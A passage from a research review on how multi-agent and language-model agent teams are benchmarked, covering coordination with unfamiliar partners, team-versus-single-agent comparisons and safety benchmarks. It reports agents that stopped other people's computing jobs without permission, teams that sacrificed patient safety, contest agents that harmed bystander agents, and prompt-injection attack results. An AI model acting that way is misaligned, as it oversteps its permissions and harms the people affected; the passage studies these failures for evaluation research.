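Two layouts had no real gap to begin with, so they cannot be used to distinguish good partners from bad ones. In Forced Coordination, the wider training nearly closed the gap, although no agent had trained with a new partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations. That conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where 60% of the gap remained. Their method also had an unusual advantage, because the extra starting situations came from games between the same ten pairs that later met in the test. An operator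 could not collect such games with a partner that does not exist yet.

Besides hiding information from some players, their replacement, OvercookedV2, has three kinds of layout built around partners:

- In "grounded coordination" layouts, only one player sees the recipe. That player can press a button that shows it to the other, at a cost.
- In "test-time" layouts there is no button, but both players learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play.
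- In "demo cook" layouts, a player can reveal the recipe only by starting to cook it.

Teams trained by self-play avoid the penalty for using the button by inventing signals that new partners don't understand, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Their self-play scores exceeded their cross-play scores by 138 to 220 points across the six layouts. Other-Play and a method that trains against a varied population raised cross-play scores in most layouts, but these remained far below ordinary self-play scores.

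### Programs that cooperate with strangers

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, largely closed this gap without a new learning algorithm. They gave a language model the rules of the game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The model could test its program only in self-play, but it was told to make the program work with independently written partners. The finished program ran without the model. The table compares six programs written by GPT-6 Astra with four trained methods. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

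| Layout | Self-play training: self-play / cross-play | Best cross-play of the four trained methods | GPT-6 Astra: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 6 | 152 / 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 6 | 161 / 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 |
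| Demo cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 |

Six programs by one model are less independent than six networks that start from random weights, because the model brings the same background knowledge to each. To check this, Chirra and colleagues worded the prompt differently for each run and also paired programs by different models, which worked together better than any earlier method had in cross-play. They also found that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, so it probably had not memorised solutions, and that the models' programs cooperated well on two new layouts. Shared common sense probably still helped, as it does when people cooperate with strangers.

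Greater capability alone did not produce compatible partners. When the researchers told the models to maximise self-play performance instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play performance. The designer's objective therefore matters as much here as the system's capability.

### Melting Pot and its contest

Cross-play tests an algorithm with partners trained by the same algorithm. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) instead tested trained agents with "background" agents, each of which the designers had trained to behave in a particular way, such as cleaning a river only when others are cleaning it. Researchers may train on a game world (the "substrate") for as long as they like, but never with the background agents used in the test. Each test scenario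 combines a substrate with a background population.

In "resident" scenarios the agents under test outnumber the background agents, and in "visitor" scenarios they are the minority. A third type fills the game with copies of one agent, which shows whether that agent depends on others to do a particular job. The score is the average return of the agents under test. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. In many of them the agents' interests partly conflict, so the benchmark covers more than teams with a shared reward.

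Leibo and colleagues trained two versions of each of three algorithms, one on individual reward and one on reward shared by the whole group. In two coordination games, two of the shared-reward versions did about as well as the individual versions in training but much worse in the test. They had met only cooperative partners in training, and the background agents in the test exploited them. The shared-reward versions also did worse on average, though in the river-cleaning game they were the only ones that learned to play much better than random.

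A public contest in 2023 used four of the substrates. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams of researchers reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight beat the best earlier baseline. The winner's agents followed hand-written rules for each game and used no learning. The top two entries did very well in a few games and badly in others.

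Many high-scoring entries also left the background agents worse off. In one recorded game, two of an entry's agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory between them. The contest score did not include the background agents' returns, so harming them did not directly lower an entry's score. This is a serious omission for a safety test, because the neighbour's grid may be the one that fails. Trivedi and colleagues recommend several measures of group welfare for future contests.

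Entrants had already been tested on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios, in a ten-day practice round where teams saw their scores and adjusted their agents. The organisers also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. A single rank hides how an entry's performance varied across scenarios, so *Beyond the high score* (2025) reanalysed the entries by relating each one's scores to the cooperative demands of each scenario.

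### Human-like partners in Hanabi

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built simulated human partners for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained networks to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from one website. Networks trained only by imitation play badly in situations missing from the data, so they trained the networks further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated behaviour. This produced four human-like agents, two for each size of game.

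These agents stay on the organisers' server. A research group must register its experiment in advance and then receives 1,000 games with them. It may train on 3,079 published human games, but it cannot train against the test partners.

Chirra and colleagues used the two-player agents and Will-Hanabi, a program that follows a published set of conventions popular with human players. In the table, "high-randomness IPPO" is IPPO with a strong incentive to keep actions random during training. Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play while partly imitating one of the model's programs.

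| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-like agents | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| High-randomness IPPO | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid, given the conventions | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

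High-randomness IPPO has almost perfect cross-play, but with human-like partners it does no better than ordinary IPPO. Its training runs converge on the same way of playing, which these partners do not share. Reporting only cross-play would therefore have made the problem look solved.

Telling the model the conventions raised its programs' score with Will-Hanabi from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. This is like telling both grid operators that the western area acts first. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with people. *MARL-BattleGrounds* reports that its learned agents cooperated poorly with both unfamiliar agents and an expert human.

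### Who should the test partners be?

The main objection to all these tests is that a different set of partners could change which method scores best. In the Hanabi table, Off-Belief Learning and Claude Fable 5.1's unaided programs score about the same when paired with the human-like agents. When paired with Will-Hanabi, the programs score almost three times as much as Off-Belief Learning, even though both sets of partners draw on the conventions of the same community of players.

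Results with human partners also depend on who the partners are. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents outscored human experts when each played Hanabi with a wide range of partners. The experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, were clearly better when paired with other experts. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a claim that an agent is "better with people" has little meaning unless the people are specified.

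One reply is to generate partners that differ as much as possible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, do this in three steps:

1. They train many candidate partners, each with the normal reward plus a random set of bonuses and penalties for particular events, such as picking up a plate. Alongside each candidate they train a "best response", an agent that learns to work with that candidate as well as possible.
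2. They select the candidates whose best responses differ most. Two partners can behave differently and still call for the same reply, in which case testing with both adds little. The measure of diversity is the determinant of a similarity matrix. For two best responses of equal weight it is 1 − s², where s is their similarity, so it rises from 0.19 to 0.99 as s falls from 0.9 to 0.1.
3. They compare the tested agent's return with the best response's return for the same partner. If a clumsy partner can earn at most 50 with anyone, an agent that earns 45 with it has done well.

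They also add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners. In Overcooked, their results agreed with an evaluation by human players. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses the same selection method to choose 12 test partners per layout from 24 or 60 candidates.

*CooT* (2025) repeated its comparison with two randomly drawn sets of partners to check how much the selection matters, and the methods' relative performance stayed stable. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on which candidates were drawn, but it is less reassuring about how the candidates were generated. If no set of bonuses produces a partner who hesitates, gets tired or misreads a signal, no selection will include one. Chirra and colleagues similarly argue that varied, unseen partners are not necessarily representative of those an agent will meet.

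Evaluations can also report the score with the worst partner alongside the average. An average can hide a few bad partnerships, and an operator who cannot choose the system's partners needs to know about them. By contrast, Hu and colleagues also reported cross-play averages without the worst of their 12 models, which raised one average from 15.32 to 18.28. The worst score should be compared with the score of a best response to the same partner. Otherwise, a partner that no algorithm can work well with will set the minimum for all of them.

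A third response is to hide the test partners, and the Hanabi challenge shows how to organise this. Secrecy stops research groups from tuning to the test, but two agents per game size cannot represent everyone who plays. A benchmark could therefore publish a generated set of partners for development and keep a hidden set, based on the partners expected in use, for the final score. Each cell of the matrix should also hold a violation rate, because none of the tests described here counts safety violations separately from return. Two grid agents that both wait may earn the same low return as two that both act, but overload different lines.

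### When a team can skip this test

A closed team does not need to work with unfamiliar partners if one operator always trains, installs and replaces its agents together. In that case an arbitrary convention does no harm and may be the most efficient solution. Training for compatibility with other partners can even lower performance. In the simple grounded-coordination layout of OvercookedV2, Other-Play lowered the self-play score from 154 to 122. A closed team still needs tests for noise and for faults in its known members.

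Few teams stay closed for long. A team loses the exemption when an operator retrains only one agent, or installs a new version area by area so that old and new agents work together. It also loses the exemption when a human controller takes over one area during an emergency, or a neighbouring company connects its own agents.

The basic test takes little extra compute for anyone who already has the ten training runs that the 2022 protocol requires. For a two-agent team, those runs give 90 mixed pairs, which need no further training. Running each pair for 32 episodes takes 2,880 episodes in total, which is enough to expose conventions that clash outright but not rare failures. In a larger team, researchers can swap in one agent at a time, which is also how most real replacements happen.

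## Do these measurements carry over to teams of language-model agents?

Some of these measurements carry over directly, including repeating runs, reporting safety alongside success, and comparing the team with a single agent. Others need changing because language-model agents exchange free text and can recruit more agents partway through a task. Many published evaluations of these teams omit the single-agent comparison, which would show whether working as a team made any difference.

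### How the teams work and learn

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, which reads the text so far and writes a message or uses a tool, such as a web browser. In a team, each agent usually has its own instructions and conversation record. It learns about the others' work through messages or shared files. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task and combines the results.

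Many developers run several copies of one trained model with different instructions, but some now train teams by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works on this kind of training and its background. The approach that takes the least compute is to train only the orchestrator and leave the other agents fixed. The clearest public example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose orchestrator learned to start up to 100 helpers. Its developers added two temporary rewards, one to stop the orchestrator from doing everything itself and one to discourage it from starting helpers that achieved nothing.

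Other groups train every agent. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained attackers to write prompts that provoke harmful output, and defenders to resist those prompts while still solving their tasks. In tests on teams of three small models, attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with up to 38% for other defences, and task accuracy barely fell. The paper reports safety and accuracy separately, but the training reward adds them together. In the second half of training, the reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for a safe one, and deducts the same amounts for failure. A correct but unsafe answer therefore earns 0.5, while a safe but wrong one loses 0.5. Accuracy can thus make up for a safety failure, which is the same weakness as in a voltage penalty that other parts of the reward can offset.

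### What the standard model leaves out

A Dec-POMDP has a fixed set of agents, each with a fixed set of actions. Zhang extends it to let the set of agents change at every step, and adds actions for starting and stopping agents. The record of a run is then an "orchestration trace", a graph of events such as starting an agent, sending a message, using a tool or combining results. Its links show which events depended on which.

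Suppose an orchestrator investigating a power cut starts one agent to read weather reports and another to read maintenance records. The trace shows what each agent contributed, but not what would have happened if the orchestrator had worked alone. Zhang points out that ordinary training runs don't allow this comparison because the alternative is never run. Evaluators could run both versions in a test environment that can be reset to an earlier point. Zhang also found no work that uses reinforcement learning to teach an orchestrator when to stop. Instead, runs end at a fixed limit or when an outside check accepts the answer.

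### Better coordination or more computing?

A benchmark that scores only task success does not show whether a team of agents succeeded by coordinating well or by using more computing. Five agents produce more text than one, and even a single agent does better when it gets several attempts. Most benchmarks in Zhang's survey have this flaw. Zhang proposes that they also report the speed gained by working in parallel, the quality of collaboration and the overhead of messages. Speed alone would not separate good coordination from extra computing, since a team of 100 agents might finish five times faster while using 50 times as much computing.

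Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's apparent gain into two parts:

team − single answer = (team − best result without communication) + (best result without communication − single answer)

The "best result without communication" must come from a method that uses no more computing than the team, such as a vote among independent answers. Only the first bracket measures coordination.

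In one set of published results, covering 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time, but a simple vote among their opening answers reached 74.7%, so the debate used more computing and lowered accuracy. Across the studies in the audit, a team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a baseline with several answers. In 53 of them, the team did not beat that baseline.

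How much computing the baseline needs depends on the claim. A cheaper baseline that does as well as the team is enough to show that communication did not help, but to show that it did help, the baseline must use at least as much computing as the team. For K agents debating over T rounds, the equivalent number of independent answers is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the text in one prompt and answer together. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 20, so a team that beats a vote among five has not yet shown that debate helps.

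In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of "thinking" tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%. Teams did better at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning.

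Tran and Kiela explain the result with information theory. If one agent has all the relevant text C, messages M written from that text cannot contain more information about the answer Y, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). The argument assumes that the agent uses the text perfectly. If the text is long or noisy, the agent may not, and a team can then catch up. The argument also does not apply when agents start with different information, as two grid operators would. Communication may still fail in that case. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between agents running on one openly available model, their debates scored below chance.

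### When nobody checks the whole system

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tests for it in teams of language-model agents. In the main task, a single agent or a team wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program.

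The instructions are to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so meeting the first goal means catching at least 27 of them, which costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. No program can meet both goals, so the test shows which one is given up.

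With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Anthropic models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from its model's results as a single agent or from the team's results on another task.

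To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. The table shows each set-up's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, before and after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

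| Set-up | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was allowed to change any part of the program. The manager wrote the document, which set out safety requirements for the whole system. Having a lead seems to have helped by ensuring that someone tested and fixed the program, while the document apparently made every coder more cautious. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

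The adjustment probably overstates how much diffusion of responsibility explains. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of cases each program had missed, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

A higher safety score is also not always an improvement, because a program can catch every case by treating everyone, including patients who don't need treatment. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's balance between safety and cost as their target, but a hospital might choose a different balance.

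### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents that share a resource but each act for a different person with a single coordinator that serves everyone. It uses 77 scenarios, usually run 20 times each. In one environment, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, agents compete to have code changes tested and merged before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, first for Claude Opus 5 and then for Claude Sonnet 5.

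| Environment | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Code changes | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |

In the fourth environment, where personal assistants arrange group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

Larger teams often did less. When four agents shared the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents acted, but only 10% did when 16 shared it. Adding a lead to direct the others improved results at every team size. A lead told to prioritize the most valuable jobs even outperformed the coordinator in teams of four and eight.

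A lead did not help the personal assistants. Their problem was timing, as they often placed an order before reading a message that had already been sent to them. To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes. With no change, 45.5% of Opus 5's reruns honoured the request, so a remedy had to beat that rate to show any benefit. The rate was 47.4% when only a lead could place the order, and 73.1% when the agent could not place it until it had read its messages.

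At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But the coordinator appears not to have had those instructions, so the result does not show that a team is better. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing a single agent with extra safety instructions.

The group's score can also conceal conflict. GPT and Qwen agents sharing the computing budget stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

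### Safety benchmarks that disagree

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026. Of these, 24 score only safety, so an agent that refuses every request can look perfect. Only two give more weight to more serious harm. Nine cover multi-agent risks, but none of them tests how one agent's error spreads through a team.

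They also ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match. The result was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which shows no sign of agreement, since four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25. But the test was weak because ten of the models tied at zero on one benchmark, InjecAgent, and so could not be ranked against each other. The benchmarks also cover different risks, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still obey instructions hidden in a web page.

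Two benchmarks that test whether models follow hidden instructions gave opposite results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three followed the instructions in every AgentDojo attack and in no InjecAgent attack. The AgentDojo figure is one minus a "security" score, so a mistake about whether a higher score is safer would make the safest models look the most vulnerable. Li, Fung and colleagues defend the result by noting that most parts of AgentDojo rank the models similarly, but those rankings would still agree if the scale were reversed.

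Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, a comparison with a single agent could have shown whether teamwork made an attack worse, but only six included one. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but they did not all count the same thing. If each message independently has a 10% chance of carrying a successful attack, a run of 20 messages has an 88% chance of containing at least one. The same system's attack success rate could therefore be 10% or 88%, depending on whether the evaluation counts messages or runs.

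### What transfers and what does not

The practice of repeating runs carries over directly to teams of language-model agents, though the number of tokens required limits how many runs are practical. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most set-ups about 30 times and reported the 10th percentile beside the mean. Thirty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. An Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens in one pass through the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish. Matching the 2022 protocol's longer test would take 320 passes, or over a trillion tokens.

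The single-agent baseline also carries over if its computing budget suits the claim. The safe success rate carries over only to tasks where a system can both succeed and stay safe. On the sepsis task it would be zero for every system, so evaluators have to report success and safety separately.

Mutual information is a practical measure of coordination when agents choose from a short list of actions, but free text has too many possible messages. Counts of specific events can replace it, such as whether anyone tested the complete program or read a message before acting. Someone has to check these counts. Paliskara and colleagues, for example, did not compare their language-model judges of consent and fabrication with human judgements. Disturbance tests need late, false or malicious messages in place of sensor noise. Results also need to be reported by team size, because a team that works with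 four agents may stall with 16.

These studies don't include close equivalents of three earlier measurements. Srinivasan and Paliskara used models that were already trained, so their repeated runs don't measure how much results would vary if developers trained the models again. Both studies used teams made up of copies of one model, so they didn't test cross-play between agents from different developers. Neither study corrected a false message partway through a run to see whether the team recovered. Changes in team membership are also rarely tested, as 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined kept the same agents throughout.

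## Can shared benchmarks lead research groups to build safer algorithms?

Shared benchmarks can change which algorithms research groups build, but there is little direct evidence that they have made those algorithms safer. SMAC and its free code helped concentrate cooperative MARL research on a few maps and one family of methods. Safety benchmarks have had a smaller effect so far, mainly by giving later groups constrained algorithms to outperform. No study appears to have compared algorithms developed with and without a shared safety benchmark, so the argument that they lead to safer algorithms is based on how researchers responded to earlier benchmarks.

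### Six ways to influence research

| Means | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free reference code | Benchmark developers | Writing the code and maintaining it for years |
| Tuned safety baselines | Developers, or a group with plenty of computing | Many training runs |
| A fixed set of tasks | Environment designers | Little computing, but less freedom for users |
| Hidden tests | An organiser independent of the entrants | Servers, staff and regular replacement of the tests |
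| Competitions | A sponsor with a realistic problem | A simulator, prizes or publicity, and computing for entries |
| Conditions for publication | Conference organisers and reviewers | Extra runs for authors and extra checks for reviewers |

When free code and baselines let a research group run a constrained algorithm with one command, the group has less reason to leave it out of its experiments. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-system tasks, provides several baselines for a single agent that switches generators on and off: ordinary PPO, a Lagrangian version with two separate costs, and two simple rules. One rule keeps every generator on, and the other switches on the cheapest first until capacity covers demand plus 5%. A benchmark for teams of agents could offer the same mix.

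Agreeing on a fixed set of tasks takes almost no computing. Gorsane and colleagues want designers to specify a minimum set of compulsory tasks, keep a record of the best published results and check new submissions. Singh and colleagues warn that a hand-picked set carries its designers' biases, and that researchers may not know which tasks matter until the field has overfitted to them.

Hidden tests and competitions move some of the cost from entrants to organisers. In the monthly tournament planned for *MARL-BattleGrounds*, the organisers will pay to retrain every submission with the same amount of computing, so no group can win simply by training for longer.

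Conferences can influence groups that would ignore a voluntary rule. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) propose a checklist for reviewers and special conference tracks that provide authors with expertise and computing resources. They note that some language-processing conferences had already told reviewers not to reject a paper just because it didn't beat the best known result. This instruction matters for safety research, where a useful algorithm may earn less reward than competing ones.

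A checklist alone may not achieve much. Machine-learning researchers already had a reproducibility checklist by 2021, which Dehghani and colleagues cite, yet many MARL papers from leading conferences in 2022 left out basic details. It is unclear how many of their authors had to complete such a list, or whether anyone checked their answers.

### How SMAC directed a field

SMAC came out in 2019 together with PyMARL, a code library that ran several algorithms on every map through one interface. The release gave researchers a hard problem, working baselines and a way to compare them. Many soon published papers that tested algorithms only on SMAC.

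After the early success of QMIX, a value decomposition method, on SMAC, value decomposition became the most common starting point for new cooperative algorithms, according to Singh and colleagues. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021, the best published win rates were at or near 100% on most of the 14 popular SMAC maps and 80–90% on a few others.

SMAC isn't the only cause of this, since VDN and QMIX predate it and work well on many tasks. But few of the 2022 papers used MAPPO as a baseline, despite its strong results on SMAC. Habit and ready-made code are plausible reasons. The rising win rates also overstate the progress, because tuning and timed routines can account for part of them.

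SMAC is good evidence that a benchmark can direct a field's effort, including towards skills that its designers did not mean to reward. A safety benchmark could do the same. For example, if agents could score well on line overloads by letting the grid fail early, research groups might spend years developing algorithms that do that.

OvercookedV2 is a more encouraging precedent. It showed that trained agents work poorly with unfamiliar partners, and the following year Chirra and colleagues' language-model programs largely solved this problem. The language models would have improved anyway, but the benchmark gave researchers a specific failure to work on and a way to show they had fixed it.

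### What shared software has standardised

Four later projects made different parts of an experiment common to many groups:

- PettingZoo standardised the interface between agents and an environment. In one version all agents act at once, and in the other they take turns. It also includes a large collection of games and simple physical tasks.
- EPyMARL extended PyMARL with more algorithms, so that researchers could train them all with the same code. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues released it with their 2021 comparison.
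- BenchMARL standardised how researchers combine an algorithm, a type of neural network and a task in one experiment.
- JaxMARL provided fast versions of popular environments, including SMAX and MaBrax, that run on graphics processors.

The interfaces are now widely used. Marchesini and colleagues gave their power-grid benchmark a PettingZoo interface and modelled their training code partly on BenchMARL. *MARL-BattleGrounds* follows JaxMARL's interface, which was inspired by PettingZoo's.

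Singh and colleagues credit the shared code in SMAC and EPyMARL with some standardisation, but they still found that published scores for QMIX varied widely. A common interface fixes how an agent exchanges information with its environment, but researchers still choose the settings, the number of runs and the tasks they report.

PettingZoo's interface also makes reward easier to report than safety. At each step, it returns a reward for every agent but has no separate field for a safety cost. Developers who want one must extend the interface or put the cost in a general-purpose field that standard training code ignores. Adding a cost field to the common interface would take little work, and every library built on it could then report safety costs by default.

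### Have safety baselines changed what groups build?

The clearest example is MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two constrained algorithms that Gu, Kuba and colleagues published in 2021. Ji and colleagues included both in Safety-Gymnasium, Marchesini and colleagues used Lagrangian MAPPO as their main constrained baseline, and Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with both.

Zheng and colleagues also designed SafeDiSTL to divide a shared cost among the agents that influenced it, which these baselines have no way to do. In one of their tests, six agents control how much traffic enters a shared central area. The area must not hold more than about 8,786 vehicles, because above that number traffic almost stops. The table shows results as a percentage of those of ordinary MAPPO, which ignores the limit.

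| Algorithm | Completed trips |
|---|---|
| MACPO | 47.6% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% |

SafeDiSTL cut the time above the limit to 0.3% of MAPPO's, and the two older constrained algorithms reduced violations to about the same level. SafeDiSTL's advantage over those two on this task was that it let far more traffic through. A comparison with MAPPO alone would have shown only that SafeDiSTL was safer.

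Such a baseline helps only if it is well tuned. Lagrangian MAPPO did little or no better than taking no action on the smallest power grid, so beating it there would prove little. Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar problem in information retrieval, the study of search engines, where an earlier analysis attributed a decade of stagnation to researchers' failure to compare new methods with the strongest available baselines.

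Tuning should also cover the safety measures. If a benchmark supplied a version of MAPPO tuned for robustness, like the one Li and colleagues tuned, researchers proposing a new "robust" algorithm would have to show that its central idea adds something that better settings don't.

### A competition with a lasting disturbance test

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which entrants train an artificial operator for a simulated grid. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, 2025) states that the series encouraged the use of artificial agents to assist human grid operators. The paper tests its own multi-agent method against several L2RPN baselines.

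The 2020 competition had a robustness track in which an adversary disconnected power lines almost at random. Losing one line could start a chain of failures elsewhere, so agents had to adapt. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) used this track to compare rule-based and learned operators. In 2026, Marchesini and colleagues built on the same simulator, kept an opponent that disconnects lines, and based their hand-written "idle" rule partly on earlier competition entries.

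A sponsor's choice of problem can also limit research for years after a competition ends. L2RPN gave one agent control of the whole grid, and Marchesini and colleagues note that research on learned grid control has mostly done the same, although real grids have several operators.

Few sponsors keep competitions going. *MARL-BattleGrounds* reviewed 16 benchmarks and games and found that most official contests attached to MARL benchmarks ran once or for a few years. Of the 16, only Honor of Kings Arena, based on a commercial battle game, still holds a yearly contest.

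### Did the 2022 protocol spread?

Some groups now use the protocol, but recent practice is mixed. Tessera and colleagues cited it in their diagnostic study of 37 scenarios. They trained each set-up ten times, tested on 32 episodes and reported the IQM with bootstrap intervals. However, they tested after every 5% of training instead of every 10,000 steps, and kept each environment's usual training length. Wijesundara and colleagues also used ten runs.

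Other recent studies used fewer:

| Work | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1* | 7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | 5 |

Zheng and colleagues do not cite the protocol, and they report means and standard deviations. They test on more episodes than it requires in two of three tasks, with 500 for moving a package and 1,000 for traffic, but use only 128 for the third, a navigation task. Marchesini and colleagues report bootstrap intervals, although they use only five runs. Groups seem to adopt the parts of the protocol that suit their problem and budget.

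These examples cannot show what share of the field follows the protocol because they are not a survey. The study by Tessera and colleagues is also weak evidence of wider uptake, because its lead author co-wrote the follow-up audit of 2022 papers, and Gorsane and colleagues thank that researcher for discussions about the protocol.

### What a complete release contains

*MARL-BattleGrounds* graded the official releases of 16 MARL benchmarks and games on 22 features. Fourteen included baseline algorithms and nine had a tool for replaying games, but only six supplied trained agents. None reserved separate maps for final testing or had a rating tool with confidence intervals.

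Their own benchmark is credited with all 22 features, which is unsurprising because they chose the list. Two of these, the recurring tournament and the population of trained agents, are only promised for the public release. The full code is also due only when a venue accepts the paper. The list includes tools for testing unfamiliar partners, but it omits safety costs, disturbance tests and counts of failed training runs, so a benchmark could have every listed feature and still give an operator no information about line overloads.

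Pant and Yu provide a better model for releasing data. Their benchmark has 20 environments based on business relationships that mix cooperation and competition. The release includes:

- the code, with an open licence and support for both PettingZoo interfaces
- 126 reference algorithms, of which 16 learn, seven follow game-theoretic solutions, two use simple rules and 101 always take the same action
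- 25,708 files of training data, with an open licence and a description that software can read
- a check that every algorithm runs in every environment
- the computing bill, which was $10,500.

The 101 constant policies are a safeguard that takes little compute. If one of them scores as well as a trained team, the task does not require agents to respond to anything. Pant and Yu also report the fraction of each algorithm's results in each environment that were finite numbers, because some training runs broke down numerically. A label of "success" or "failure" would hide how often this happened.

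With raw data, other researchers can correct a benchmark's conclusions without repeating the training. Gorsane and colleagues relied on such data for their reanalysis of SMAC. A group interested in safety could likewise identify the worst tenth of episodes in old data, if the developers had saved the costs for each episode instead of averages.

### Will groups simply optimise the measure?

Groups will optimise whatever measure decides who wins, and a public leaderboard makes this easier because each published score gives the next group some information about the test. Dehghani and colleagues summarise a theoretical result showing that designers who see the scores of i earlier models on N test cases can, in the worst case, raise the next score by an amount that grows with √(i/N) without real improvement. Once there are many more submissions than test cases, the score may no longer indicate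 quality. They also cite the 2015 ImageNet image-recognition contest as a case where an entrant gained an advantage through extra access to the test.

In practice the damage can be much smaller. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle competitions that found no significant overfitting of this kind in classification contests. MARL benchmarks may be more vulnerable to it because they often have only a few maps, while those contests had thousands of test examples. *MARL-BattleGrounds*, for instance, has five test maps and a planned monthly tournament.

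Hidden and regularly replaced tests reduce this problem, but they cannot fix a bad measure. The Melting Pot contest had hidden scenarios, yet some high-scoring entries harmed the other agents. Before publishing a measure, designers therefore need to look for unsafe ways to score well on it, for example by training an agent to maximise the measure and watching what the agent does.

### Does the choice of tasks decide the winner?

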